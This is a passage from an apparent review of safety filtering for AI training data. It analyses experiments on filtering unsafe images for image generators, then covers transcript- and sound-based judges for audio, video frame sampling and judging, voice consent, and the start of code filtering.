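The share of unsafe images in a corpus seems to matter more than their total number, so a larger corpus probably doesn't need a stricter filter just because it has more of them. The original corpus has eight times as many unsafe images as the random subset of one million images, but the same share. The models' rates were 20.6% and 21.5%, a difference that could be chance. The last corpus in the table has the same 96,000 unsafe images as the original, but they make up 9.6% of its data, and its model's rate was 26.2%. This also means that developers can dilute unsafe images instead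 of removing them, since adding seven million safe pictures to the last corpus would turn it into the original one.

The smallest corpus is an exception. Its model had a higher rate, 23.5%, even though the corpus had the same share of unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues think that 100,000 images are too few and too uniform for the model to learn well.

The higher rate could come from repetition, as the team acknowledges. Every model processed 25.6 million images in training (256 in each of 100,000 steps), whatever the size of its corpus. It therefore saw each image about three times if it trained on the original corpus, but about 26 times if its corpus had one million images. The model trained on the last corpus saw the same unsafe images as the model trained on the original, but eight times as often.

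To separate the two explanations, the team trained another model for 200,000 steps on a corpus with 0.6% unsafe images. By the end, it had seen roughly as many unsafe images, counting repeats, as the model trained on the original corpus had after 100,000 steps. On a sample of 4,000 prompts, its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8% in the second half of training, while the original-corpus model's rate was 20.0%. This supports the team's view that the share of unsafe images matters more than repeated exposure. But the gap between the models is only 1.2 points, each rate has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, and the team trained this model once. The team therefore limits its final claim to a fixed amount of training.

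### What remains at 0%

Even after the team removed every image that LlavaGuard flagged, 16.6% of the outputs were unsafe. That is four times the reduction that filtering achieved, so explaining the remaining unsafe outputs matters more than the reduction.

The unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed could account for a noticeable part of what remains. The team checked the filtered corpus with the three other judges, and 1.0% of it was flagged by at least two of them. They consider this far too little to explain the result. But 1.0% is close to the 1.2% in the original corpus, which added four points by their own measurements, and the curve is steepest near zero.

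The team also built a stricter corpus, admitting an image only if all four judges rated it safe. This removed another 14.7% of the images, mostly because of Llama Guard, and the rate fell to 13.6%. Random variation between training runs could explain this drop. The stricter corpus may still have contained unsafe images that all four judges missed, though there must have been far fewer of them.

| Images the team kept | Number of images | Unsafe outputs |
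|---|---|---|
| Safe according to LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| Safe according to all four judges | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| Safe according to LlavaGuard, small sample | 769,000 | 15.3% |
| Safe according to all four judges, small sample | 769,000 | 13.8% |
| Real photographs, safe according to LlavaGuard | 1.49 million | 23.1% |

Generated training pictures might also have some peculiarity that causes the problem. The team took 1.5 million real images from MONET, whose developers had already run them through a safety filter, and removed the 0.94% that LlavaGuard still flagged. The model trained on the rest did worse, with 23.1% unsafe outputs. Corpus size probably doesn't explain this, because small samples of generated pictures gave much lower rates. The real images also had different captions and probably showed a wider range of people and situations. No model in the study was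 trained on the unfiltered real images, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering helps with them, and real images are what most developers need to filter.

LlavaGuard may misclassify some outputs as unsafe. After 25,000 training steps, it flagged about 33% of the images from the model trained on the filtered corpus, twice the final rate. The early rate may be higher because partly trained models draw distorted bodies, which LlavaGuard misclassifies as injuries or nudity. This is more likely than the model learning to draw unsafe images and then forgetting how. The finished models draw much better, but some of the remaining 16.6% could still be such errors. People would have to check a sample of the images to estimate how many.

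A larger model made little difference. With 3.6 billion parameters, the rates were 19.7% on the original corpus and 16.3% on the filtered one.

For 256 of the prompts, the team generated 16 pictures each with a model trained on the filtered corpus. Of these prompts, 57% never produced an unsafe picture, 2% always did, and about 40% sometimes did. The rate of 16% per picture therefore understates a persistent user's chance of getting an unsafe picture, since more than 40% of the prompts produced at least one in 16 tries.

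### What the text encoder contributes

The text encoder learned from its own training data, which the team didn't filter. Even if the generator's training images include no naked people, the encoder has learned what "naked" means and how it relates to words such as "skin" and "body". To test how much this matters, the team trained the generator with two other encoders: the text half of CLIP, and SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further to weaken its representation of unsafe content.

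| Text encoder | Original corpus | Filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

Filtering lowered the rate by three to four points with every encoder. The team says that SafeCLIP lowers the remaining rate by 42%, but that is relative to T5-Gemma, a different kind of model. Compared with ordinary CLIP, the reduction is from 14.7% to 9.6%, or about 35%. Starting with CLIP and the original corpus, switching to SafeCLIP would lower the rate by 5.5 points, more than the 3.8 points from filtering the images. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) reports a similar benefit from putting a safety-trained encoder into the existing Stable Diffusion 1.4.

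A generator with a safer encoder may still be able to draw unsafe pictures. SafeCLIP may just pass on a vaguer version of the request, so that the generator draws something milder than it could. In that case, SafeCLIP works more like a prompt filter inside the model than a limit on what the generator can draw.

The team also tried to remove the unsafe signal directly from T5-Gemma's output. They separately averaged the numerical representations of 400 unsafe prompts and 400 safe ones, took the difference as an "unsafe direction", and removed that direction from every prompt's representation before generating the picture. The rate did not improve, going from 15.6% to 16.8%. Removing a random direction had no effect either. They conclude that the remaining problem lies mainly in the generator. But the test only rules out that a single direction in the encoder's output carries the unsafe meaning,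 which could easily be spread over many directions.

### Can a generator combine safe parts into an unsafe picture?

Friedrich and colleagues infer that the generator composes unsafe pictures from parts it learned from safe ones. A model that has seen people in swimwear, bare shoulders and classical statues may be able to draw a naked person, and one that has seen people lying down and red paint may be able to draw a corpse. This is plausible, but they inferred it by ruling out other explanations, and they didn't fully rule out that the filter missed some unsafe images or that the judges were mistaken.

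Better evidence would come from testing a combination known to be missing from the training data. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models on simple drawings of shapes so that they could control exactly what each model saw. Diffusion models also turn noise into pictures step by step. After training on pictures with two to seven circles, the models drew the right number only about half the time when asked for numbers outside that range (zero, one, eight or nine). How well they made new combinations of familiar properties, such as a colour and a shape, depended more on how many different combinations they had seen than on the number of pictures. If this carries over to larger models, a corpus of millions of varied scenes should be good training for making new combinations, including unwanted ones.

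Other recent results are mixed. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports that a special sampling method can make trained models generate unseen combinations, in tests on coloured digits and celebrity faces. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) found that standard diffusion models struggle to combine what they have learned when the result lies outside their training distribution. Its conclusions apply to basic models, and it suggests other designs may do better.

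The work by Creţu and colleagues is closest to the practical problem. Child safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of training data that includes adult sexual content, because a model might combine the two. The researchers tested this with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Their best filter found about 94% of the pictures of children, but the filtered models could still draw the combination, though less reliably. A filter can therefore catch most of the examples and still leave the ability in place. The models may have composed the combination from separate parts, or they may have learned it from missed pictures that showed children with glasses.

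They also simulated a perfect filter by prompting Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. None of their prompts produced the character. Removing something from the training data can therefore limit what a model draws, but only if the removal is complete, and most kinds of harmful images are made up of ordinary things. OpenAI's GLIDE could not draw people after its developers removed all pictures of people from its training data, and that limitation is too severe for most uses.

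### Visible things and meanings

Filtering did not affect all kinds of harm equally. The table gives the number of unsafe pictures per 10,000 outputs for six of the nine categories:

| Category | Share of the unsafe training images | Filtered (0%) | Original (1.2%) | Most contaminated (9.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 271 | 454 | 507 |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 239 | 320 | 388 |
| Violence | 14.3% | 498 | 547 | 711 |
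| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 292 | 372 | 368 |
| Hate | 3.2% | 57 | 45 | 121 |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 23 | 18 | 60 |

Filtering the original corpus reduced nudity by 40%, by far the largest effect. Hate and self-harm didn't decrease at all. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this difference to the kind of knowledge each category requires. To draw nudity, a model must learn from examples what it looks like. Whether a scene humiliates someone depends on context, which may come from the prompt and the text encoder regardless of which images the generator was trained on.

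The results support this less clearly than the team suggests. By LlavaGuard's count, the original corpus had only about 3,100 hateful pictures and about 200 of self-harm, so filtering could remove very little. With the most contaminated corpus, to which the team had added about 81,000 copies of images in every category, hateful outputs were twice as common as with the filtered corpus, and self-harm outputs were almost three times as common. Both rose proportionally more than nudity did, so they may depend on the training data once it contains enough such images. But the counts are small, and the added self-harm pictures were the same 200 or so images repeated hundreds of times.

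Weapons don't fit the explanation well either. A gun is as visible as a naked body, and weapons and drugs made up the largest share of the unsafe images, but filtering them had only a modest effect. One reason could be that LlavaGuard allows weapons in safe settings, so a model trained on the filtered corpus can still learn what a gun looks like from hunting and museum pictures. An adversarial prompt then supplies the dangerous setting.

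This suggests sorting a constitution's rules differently, by whether the acceptable images still contain everything a model needs to break the rule. A rule against nudity removes most pictures of what it forbids. A rule against threatening people with guns leaves pictures of guns and of people, and a rule against humiliating a religious group leaves pictures of its members, its symbols and any object that could be placed beside them as an insult. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) describes this problem for prompts, where several acceptable elements can together produce a picture with a harmful meaning. Even if a judge applied a rule about meaning perfectly and removed every hateful picture, the generator could still learn all the elements from the remaining images.

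Developers could extend such a rule to the elements themselves, but they would lose far more good data. It seems more reasonable to filter strictly for visible things that have few acceptable uses in pictures, and to handle harmful meanings by screening prompts and outputs. Friedrich and colleagues recommend a similar division. However, users of open-weight models can switch off the screening.

### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

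Developers usually train a generator further before release, often on a small set of attractive pictures. The team did this with all seven models, using about 3,100 pictures that all four judges considered safe. Every model became less safe:

| Corpus | Before fine-tuning | After | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| Original | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 5% unsafe | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
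| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |

Friedrich and colleagues stress that the order of the models stayed the same and that the gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated narrowed only from 9.8 to 6.9 points. The gap between the filtered and the original corpus is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to filter an ordinary corpus. It shrank from 4.0 to 1.3 points, so filtering lost about two thirds of its benefit. SafeCLIP didn't prevent the increase, which was 9.4 points in a shorter test, but the model with SafeCLIP remained about six points safer than the one with T5-Gemma.

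In text, the filtered models of *Deep Ignorance* regained none of the missing knowledge from training on harmless Wikipedia articles. The results may differ because the two experiments measure different things. Safe pictures can't teach a model a dangerous fact, but they can make it better at drawing whatever the prompt describes. The team's suggested explanation is that prettier and more realistic pictures are more often recognisably unsafe, but this fits poorly with the high rates of flagged pictures from the half-trained models, whose pictures were worse. LlavaGuard may flag very bad pictures by mistake and very good ones correctly, in which case a model's rate could fall and then rise again as its pictures improve. Fine-tuning on safe pictures of average quality would help test this.

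Earlier studies found a similar effect in models that had learned unsafe content before developers suppressed it. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned such models on Pokémon pictures. The share of unsafe outputs rose from 3.9% to 20.0% in one set-up but hardly changed in another. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), a model that had been made to forget cars drew them again after fine-tuning, even when the prompt asked for an aeroplane. Fine-tuning probably uncovered knowledge that was still in these models. A filtered model should have less to uncover, yet the cleanest of the four large-corpus models in *No Safe Dose* had the largest increase.

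Fine-tuning is a bigger problem if someone wants to undo the filter. Creţu and colleagues found that even a perfectly filtered model can learn a missing concept from examples. After fine-tuning on pictures of the Pokémon character, Stable Diffusion could draw it, including with glasses on. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives open-weight models no protection against people who fine-tune them to undo it. O'Brien and colleagues reached a less harsh conclusion for text, where the attack took much longer.

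### Replications and video

No other team seems to have repeated the experiment in *No Safe Dose*. Computing needs shouldn't prevent it, since the original training runs averaged about 123 processor-hours each, and the original team has released its models and labels to researchers. The most useful addition would be pairs of models, one trained on filtered photographs and one on unfiltered, with people checking some of the outputs.

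No comparable experiment appears to exist for video generators, though some developers do filter their training data. The pipeline for *Waver* (2025), for example, removes unsafe clips. *Pulling The REINS* (2026), which proposes a way to steer video models away from unsafe content during generation, lists prompt filters and output filters as the existing safeguards and doesn't mention filtering the training data. The image results are a reason to expect a partial benefit for video too, but a video model could combine harmless movements into a harmful scene. Speech and music generators would need separate tests, and developers would first need a judge for each that can find the unsafe recordings.

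## Is a transcript or a few frames enough to judge audio and video?

Judging a recording takes the fewest resources if developers first turn it into text. A speech recogniser transcribes the speech, and the developers run their existing text judge on the transcript with the same constitution. For video, they can run an image judge on a few still frames.

How much these shortcuts miss depends partly on what the model will learn from. If developers train a language model on only the words of a lecture, the transcript gives the text judge everything the model will learn from. A speech generator also learns from the voice, tone and background noise, so a transcript covers only part of its training data.

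### What a transcript leaves out

The sentence "you have a lovely family" can be a compliment or a threat, often depending on the tone, which a transcript leaves out. A transcript also doesn't show whether the speaker is a child, whether the voice imitates a politician, or whether someone is screaming in the background. An instrumental recording of a fascist anthem has no words to transcribe.

Kang, Fang and Li (*AudioGuard*, 2026) collected the policies of more than 20 platforms, such as Spotify, Zoom and Discord, to find out which rules audio needs, and used a language model to help extract them. Many of the rules are about what people say, but some are about sounds without words, such as distress screams, or about imitating a public figure's voice. Others are about combinations, such as sexual talk in a child's voice. These resemble hateful memes, because the words may be acceptable from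 an adult and the voice is harmless on its own.

The AudioGuard judge handles words and sounds separately. One part processes the sound wave and scores it for harmful sounds and for types of speaker, such as a child or a celebrity. The other part transcribes the speech and judges the text. A last step combines the two results according to the application's rules. For example, a voice-cloning service may block a celebrity's voice regardless of the words, while another service may block it only when it is used to spread false information.

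Kang and colleagues report that AudioGuard was 15% more accurate than Gemini 3, Google's general-purpose model, and took about half the time. However, they built their own test set of more than 10,000 clips to be hard for transcript-based judges, keeping an unsafe clip only if ordinary moderation of its transcript had failed to flag it. The test set is useful for checking whether a judge can use more than the words, but it doesn't measure how much harm a transcript filter would miss in an ordinary corpus.

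AudioGuard is meant for screening deployed products, but its design would also suit filtering training data. Developers could store each clip's sound scores and transcript and reuse them when a rule changes, as they could with Song and colleagues' facts about pictures.

### How much do transcription errors matter?

The usual measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

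Here S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words people said. Even an error rate of 2% can mislead a judge, because the verdict may depend on just a few words. If the recogniser turns "kill him" into "call him", that single mistake removes the threat from the transcript.

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) measured how such errors affect a judge. They started with 100 harmless synthetic conversations in English. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to make it unsafe, in eight categories and at five levels of severity, producing 24,000 unsafe versions. A speech synthesiser then spoke each new turn in the original speaker's voice. Human raters given both audio and text recognised 97% of a sample of the unsafe conversations, but also flagged 15% of the harmless ones.

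The judges in the experiment scored each conversation from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). For each of five levels of severity, Ivry and Watanabe calculated how far the average score fell below that of the harmless conversations. Their main measure, which they call sensitivity, is the smallest of these drops. A sensitivity of 0 or less means that, for at least one level, the judge scored unsafe conversations at least as high on average as harmless ones.

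| Judge | Input | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | Exact transcript | 0.457 |
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | Transcript by Whisper Large | 0.282 |
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | Transcript by Whisper Base | 0.288 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Sound and exact transcript | 0.280 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Sound only | 0.154 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Sound and exact transcript | 0.231 |
| MERaLiON-2 | Sound only | 0.23 |

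Llama's sensitivity fell by more than a third when it was given transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, instead of exact ones. Ivry and Watanabe argue that small errors erase the few words that reveal the harm. This probably explains only part of the drop. In unsafe turns, the word error rate was 5.27% for Whisper Base and 1.95% for Whisper Large, yet Llama did about equally well with both. At Whisper Large's rate, about two thirds of 20-word turns would have no errors if errors were independent. Other differences from the exact transcripts that both versions share, such as punctuation or unclear boundaries between speakers, may matter as much as the wrong words.

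Even with flawed transcripts, Llama was about as sensitive as the best of the audio judges. Although transcription lost a lot of information, giving the sound to one of these audio models was no better. All of these judges are small, but a stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also no more sensitive when given the sound. That result comes from a second comparison in the same paper, which gives very different values for some of the models in the table (0.048 instead of 0.280 for Audio Flamingo 3 with both inputs), so small differences between judges mean little.

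Lower sensitivity also doesn't necessarily mean lower recall, because a judge whose scores drop less can still separate safe from unsafe conversations if its scores are consistent. The experiment doesn't show how many unsafe conversations a transcript filter would let through.

Sound did help with some kinds of harm. Ivry and Watanabe also tested whether a judge's average scores put the levels of severity in the right order. For hate, audio judges ordered about 54% of the pairs of levels correctly from the transcript alone and 71% with the sound added. For deception, the share rose from 61% to 76%. To check whether judges react to the way people speak, the researchers reversed the recordings in 160-millisecond pieces, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves much of the rhythm and loudness. Some judges still reacted, but this did not consistently improve their verdicts.

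Synthetic English is easy for a speech recogniser to transcribe. Recognisers usually make more mistakes on real recordings, which contain noise, overlapping speech, and languages and accents that are rare in their training data. A transcript filter would therefore tend to miss more harm in those recordings. It may also remove more harmless ones, because recognisers sometimes output sentences that nobody said, particularly during silence or music. Kang and colleagues found that training a judge on one language can also improve it in others, but a better judge can't recover words that the recogniser got wrong.

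Researchers still choose transcripts for practical reasons. In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) tested the safety of speech models in five languages. They transcribed the spoken requests with Whisper and had GPT-5.5 judge the models' answers from text because, they say, judges that work directly from audio do not yet perform well enough.

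### Judging abuse from the sound

*ADIMA* (Gupta, Sharon and colleagues, 2022), an earlier project, skipped transcription. The paper argued that speech recognisers are especially unreliable for swear words, because these are rare in the recognisers' training data and people often don't pronounce them fully. The team collected 11,775 recordings in ten Indian languages, averaging about 20 seconds, from conversations that users had reported in public chatrooms on the social network ShareChat. Three annotators per language marked a recording as abusive if it contained abusive words or phrases, and 43% did.

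The team converted each recording into numerical features with an existing audio model and trained small classifiers on these features. The classifiers were between 70% and 86% accurate, depending on the language and the audio model, and mostly around 80%. For Hindi, the best classifier used an audio model trained on Indian speech and was 79.7% accurate. A classifier using a model trained to recognise general sounds, such as those of animals or machines, was almost as accurate, at 78.6%.

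A classifier trained on one language also worked in others. One trained only on Tamil recordings reached a macro-F1 of 83.4 on Punjabi, compared with 82.0 for one trained on Punjabi. The difference could be chance, since there were only about 350 test recordings per language, but the Tamil classifier still did strikingly well. Tamil and Punjabi belong to different language families, so shared swear words are unlikely to explain the result. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the classifiers respond to pitch, loudness and emotion.

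If so, a filter using this method would work in languages without a good speech recogniser, but it may mainly detect anger. It would then tend to flag heated arguments about football and pass a slur said calmly. The labels partly hide this problem because angry people swear more. Gupta and colleagues didn't test a transcript-based judge on the same recordings, so their results don't show which approach works better.

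Accuracy of about 80% is also far too low for filtering on its own. Suppose 1% of a corpus is abusive, and the classifier catches 80% of the abusive recordings but wrongly flags 20% of the acceptable ones. Only about 4% of the recordings it removes would be abusive, and the developers would lose a fifth of their good data. The classifier could still serve as a first pass that selects recordings for a slower judge.

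### What large audio corpora filter for

Developers already discard most of the audio they collect, but mainly to improve quality and balance. *LAION-Audio-XL* (Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus for training models that match sounds with descriptions, as CLIP does for images. The corpus comes from LAION, the organisation behind the image dataset that contained child abuse images. About 1.18 billion of the 1.48 billion clips collected came from YouTube videos with a licence that allows reuse.

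| Step | Clips left | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting clips | 1.48 billion | |
| Removing silence, duplicates and clips from benchmarks | 1.28 billion | Less wasted computing and fairer tests |
| Selecting by category | 500 million | Balance between kinds of sound |
| Keeping only clips of up to 30 seconds | 366 million | Better models with less computing |

To select clips by category, the team used a classifier to sort them into 3,718 kinds of sound. They kept a smaller share of the common kinds and set minimums for rare sounds, languages and strong emotions. This step and the cut by length reduced speech from 75% of the corpus to 45%.

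None of these main steps checks whether a clip is harmful. The minimums may even keep some harmful clips in the data, because screams and gunfire are rare. But the pipeline also predicts the speaker's age, gender, language and emotion, to help balance the data and write captions. Developers could reuse those labels in a safety filter, for instance to find clips with a child's voice and then judge what the child says.

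Meituan's LongCat team (2026) started with 19.9 million hours of web audio and kept 3.2 million, about 16%, to train *LongCat-Next*, a model that processes and generates text, images and speech. The team removed duplicates and recordings that were noisy or had poor sound quality. It also transcribed the speech with two recognisers and removed recordings where the two transcripts differed. It then grouped the recordings by voice and reduced the very common groups, which often came from speech synthesisers, and the very rare ones.

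These steps also concern quality and balance. They may remove some harm by accident, since a filter for background noise probably discards many recordings of fights and explosions. But they could also exclude people, as the CLIP filter did in the audit by Hong and colleagues. Two recognisers are more likely to disagree about an unusual accent than about a newsreader's, and a speaker with an unusual voice can end up in a rare group. LAION's minimums do the opposite, at least for rare languages. Neither team reports how its filtering changed the mix of accents.

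Audits of audio datasets are still scarce. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examined seven audio datasets and found bias against women, toxic stereotypes and a lot of copyrighted work. A later version of the study concludes that little is known about the datasets behind current audio models. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group that traces the origins of training data, makes a similar complaint about speech and video in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*.

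There is also little information about the resulting models. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 38 speech models that can follow instructions and found that only 11 documented a safety evaluation and the languages it covered. None of the audio studies described here compared a model trained on filtered recordings with one trained on unfiltered recordings, as Friedrich and colleagues did for images.

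### Copyrighted music in the background

Stability AI ran a more targeted search when it built Stable Audio Open, a model that generates sounds and music from text prompts. Evans, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Audio Open*, wanted to train it only on recordings with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work under certain conditions. Most came from Freesound, a website for sharing them. An uploader's licence doesn't cover material they had no right to share, such as a pop song playing in the background of a recording made in a café.

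The team first used a music classifier to select every recording with at least 30 seconds of music. They set the threshold low enough that the classifier missed none of their music examples. A company that specialises in identifying copyrighted music then checked the selected recordings, and the team removed those it flagged. Most of these were field recordings with copyrighted music in the background. For the dataset's tracks from the Free Music Archive, the team searched a database of copyrighted music for matching titles and artists, and people reviewed the possible matches.

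A transcript or title would not have revealed most of the field recordings, because the problem was not in the words or the main subject. The two-stage search is a good model for other rules about sound. A cheap classifier with high recall selects candidates, and a more precise, more expensive check decides. The Freesound search may still have missed some songs. A recording with 20 seconds of music never reached the company, and the team had set the threshold using tracks that were mainly music, which are easier to recognise than a radio behind traffic noise.

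The final dataset has 486,492 recordings, or about 7,300 hours. LAION-Audio-XL is about 190 times as long. Sending every clip with music to an outside company might cost too much at that scale. Developers could instead do the matching themselves, comparing clips against fingerprints of known songs much as they compare images against hashes.

### Voices and consent

A recording also contains the speaker's voice, which can identify them. *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (2023), a review of the research literature, lists fraud, deepfakes and the use of such biometric data without consent among the risks of speech models. People have since used cloned voices to run financial scams and spread misinformation.

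A Creative Commons licence on a video doesn't show that the people speaking in it consented. The person who uploads an interview to YouTube can allow others to reuse it, but the person being interviewed may never have agreed to that, let alone to training a speech generator. The LongCat team used the groups of similar voices in its web audio to create reference voices, and synthesised 1.2 million hours of speech with them. The team doesn't mention permission from the speakers when it describes this step.

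Savoldi and colleagues had 52 researchers write and record harmful requests for their test, and only half agreed to the release of their recordings. Some worried that others might recognize their voice and associate it with the harmful content. The share would probably be higher for ordinary speech, such as podcasts or lectures, but the result is still a reason not to assume that speakers would agree to every use of their voice.

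A constitution can contain the rule "remove voices of people who have not consented", but no judge can apply it by listening, because a recording doesn't establish whether the speakers consented. Developers would need records of where each clip came from and what the speakers agreed to. If a person later asked for every recording of their voice to be removed, developers would have to create a voiceprint of that person and compare it with the whole corpus, which itself uses biometric data.

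Speakers and musicians also have little way to find out whether a developer used their recordings. One approach is membership inference, which tests whether a model behaves as if it had trained on a recording, for instance by predicting it unusually well. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) found this unreliable for a single recording. Combining the weak evidence from many recordings worked much better, even with fairly small collections. A musician with several albums might therefore be able to show that a developer used them, but someone who appears in one clip probably couldn't. The study recommends that developers keep some recordings out of training, because auditors need them for comparison.

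Removing a person's recordings from the training data respects their wishes, but it doesn't protect them from voice cloning. Many speech generators can imitate a voice from a short sample supplied by the user, even if that voice wasn't in the training data. The filtered text models of *Deep Ignorance* had a similar weakness, since they could use the missing knowledge when someone put it in the prompt. To prevent imitation, developers would have to train a model that can't copy a voice from a sample, or restrict which samples users can supply. Stable Audio Open avoids the problem because it can't generate intelligible speech.

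### Splitting a video into shots and frames

A video adds pictures to the sound, and ten minutes at 30 frames per second contain 18,000 of them. Developers therefore usually start by splitting a video into shots, the continuous stretches between two cuts. Software compares neighbouring frames and marks a cut where the picture changes abruptly, though it can miss slow fades. Video generators mostly train on such short clips, because a model learning continuous movement gains little from a jump between two scenes. A judge can then score each shot, but without the context the other shots would have provided.

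The judge usually receives only some of the frames in a shot. Even at one frame per second, a ten-minute video yields 600 images. Judging them would take about 45 seconds on one processor with the smallest version of LlavaGuard, but 17 hours on four processors with CLUE and its largest model.

Sampling fewer frames saves time but misses short events. At one frame per second, something visible for 0.3 seconds has a 30% chance of appearing in a sampled frame. If a model accepts only 32 frames, spread evenly over ten minutes, the frames are about 19 seconds apart, so a five-second assault has about a 27% chance of appearing in any of them. Developers can improve these odds by taking at least one frame from every shot, since a new shot is more likely to show something new than the next second of the same shot.

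*OutSafe-Bench* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the simple method for its 450 videos. It takes one frame per second and limits videos to five minutes, because most models handle long videos poorly. The benchmark tests whether models produce harmful answers, and it converts everything to text before the judges score it.

The benchmark's filtering makes video look easier to judge than it is. A model described the sampled frames, and the team checked the descriptions for certain safety-related keywords. They excluded images that the model could not describe accurately and applied the same check to the frames. The benchmark therefore probably lacks many videos whose harm is hard to put into words, which a text-based judge would be most likely to get wrong.

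### One wrong frame in ten minutes

If developers remove a video whenever the judge flags one of its frames, wrong flags add up as they do for other long items. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable frames. If its mistakes are independent, the share of acceptable ten-minute videos with at least one flagged frame is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

However, as with the images on a web page, the mistakes are not independent, because two frames taken one second apart in the same shot are often almost identical. If the video has 100 shots, and the judge gives every frame in a shot the same verdict but makes independent mistakes between shots, the share of acceptable videos lost falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Shots from the same video also resemble each other, so a judge that mistakes swimwear for nudity may flag half the shots in a swimming lesson and none in a cookery programme. In the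 extreme case, where every frame of a video gets the same verdict, the developers would lose only 0.1% of the acceptable videos.

The true figure must be between 0.1% and 45%, and the error rate per frame alone doesn't determine where. Developers can measure it by running the judge on a sample of complete, acceptable videos and counting how many it flags. The sample should contain the kinds of video in their corpus, because a few kinds, such as sport, medicine and dance, will probably account for most of the losses.

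Similar frames also make it harder to catch harmful videos. Suppose a violation appears in five sampled frames and the judge recognises 80% of such frames. If its mistakes were independent, it would miss all five only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But if the frames are so similar that it gets either all five right or all five wrong, it would miss the violation 20% of the time. Sampling more frames from the same shot therefore improves recall less than it would if the mistakes were independent.

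Developers could instead require at least three flagged frames before removing a video. If mistakes were independent, this would cut the loss of acceptable videos from 45% to about 2%. But real mistakes cluster in consecutive frames, so a six-second shot of a beach could easily produce six wrong flags. The rule would also let through any violation that lasts less than two seconds, because it can't appear in three sampled frames.

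### When the frames are harmless one by one

Suppose one frame shows a man lying on the ground and another shows him standing while someone reaches towards him. The video may show an attack if he is standing first, or a rescue if he is on the ground first. A judge that scores each frame separately and takes the highest score would give both videos the same result. Some harmful content is also recognizable only from movement, such as a threatening gesture in which no single hand position is meaningful.

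Harmful content can also be split between sound and pictures. A speaker may say "now add this to that" while the camera shows the labels on two bottles. The transcript doesn't say what to mix, and the frames show only two bottles. A judge needs the words and pictures together, in the right order, to recognise the danger. In the image results, vision-language models had trouble combining even one picture with one sentence, so they may struggle with video too.

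The LongCat team splits videos into scenes, takes key frames, extracts the text from both the speech and the picture, and arranges all this in order, like an illustrated article. An existing judge for web pages with images could score such a document more easily than the original video. If a model trains only on these documents, the judge would receive everything the model learns from. But a video generator learns from all the frames, and the judge would miss the movement between the key frames.

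### Written policies for video

Developers can apply a constitution to video by giving a vision-language model the rules and a series of frames, but the long prompt makes this slow. SafeWatch, a video judge from 2024, reduces the work by processing the rules in parallel, which also keeps their order from affecting the verdict, and by keeping only the parts of the video that seem relevant to each rule. Selecting parts helps when a violation is visible for a few seconds of a long video, but if the system discards the wrong part, the judge can't recover it. CLUE had a similar risk because it skipped rules that didn't seem to match a picture.

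SafeWatch also screens videos rather than training corpora, and a corpus would need some different rules. A platform may allow a news report about a massacre because viewers understand the context. Once developers cut the report into five-second clips for a generator, some clips show only the violence. The constitution would have to specify whether the news exception for the full video also covers its clips. If it does, developers need to judge the video before splitting it and store the verdict with every clip.

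Developers of video generators seldom disclose enough for outsiders to assess such choices. To judge how well a step like Waver's removal of unsafe clips works, outsiders would need to know the written rules, how many clips were removed, how many frames of each clip the judge received, and whether it also received the sound. Sound matters most for generators that produce speech and other audio along with the picture, because a filter that checks only the frames can't detect unsafe speech in the training data.

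## Can the same rules be applied to source code?

Source code seems to be the easiest case after ordinary text, because it is text. A language model can read a program without an image encoder or a speech recogniser, so it judges the same characters that the trained model will learn from. Developers can also check a program's grammar automatically or run it, which they can't do with a photograph.

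A judge built for prose can misread code. "Kill all orphaned children" would break a rule against violence on most web pages, but in a program it is an ordinary comment about stopping background processes. IBM's *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes counting listed abusive words in each file and removing only files above a threshold, which the developers set partly by inspecting files themselves.

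Harmful programs can also look harmless, because the harm may depend on what a program does when it runs, why its author wrote it, or where someone uses it, and none of this may be visible in the file. For example, a command that erases a disk is routine on a test machine but disastrous on a hospital's server.

Most research on filtering code is about which files make a model better at programming, not which make it safer. It is still relevant because a safety filter would also have to score billions of files.

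### How Seed-Coder scores a file

*Seed-Coder* (2025), by ByteDance's Seed team, describes a method close in form to constitutional filtering. The team collected repositories from GitHub, a popular site for sharing code. Removing duplicates and files with syntax errors cut the raw data by about 98%. For the rest, the team wrote a page of criteria and put them in the prompt of a judge model:

- Readability: useful comments, consistent formatting and sensible names.
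- Modularity: functions that are not too long and have one clear task each.
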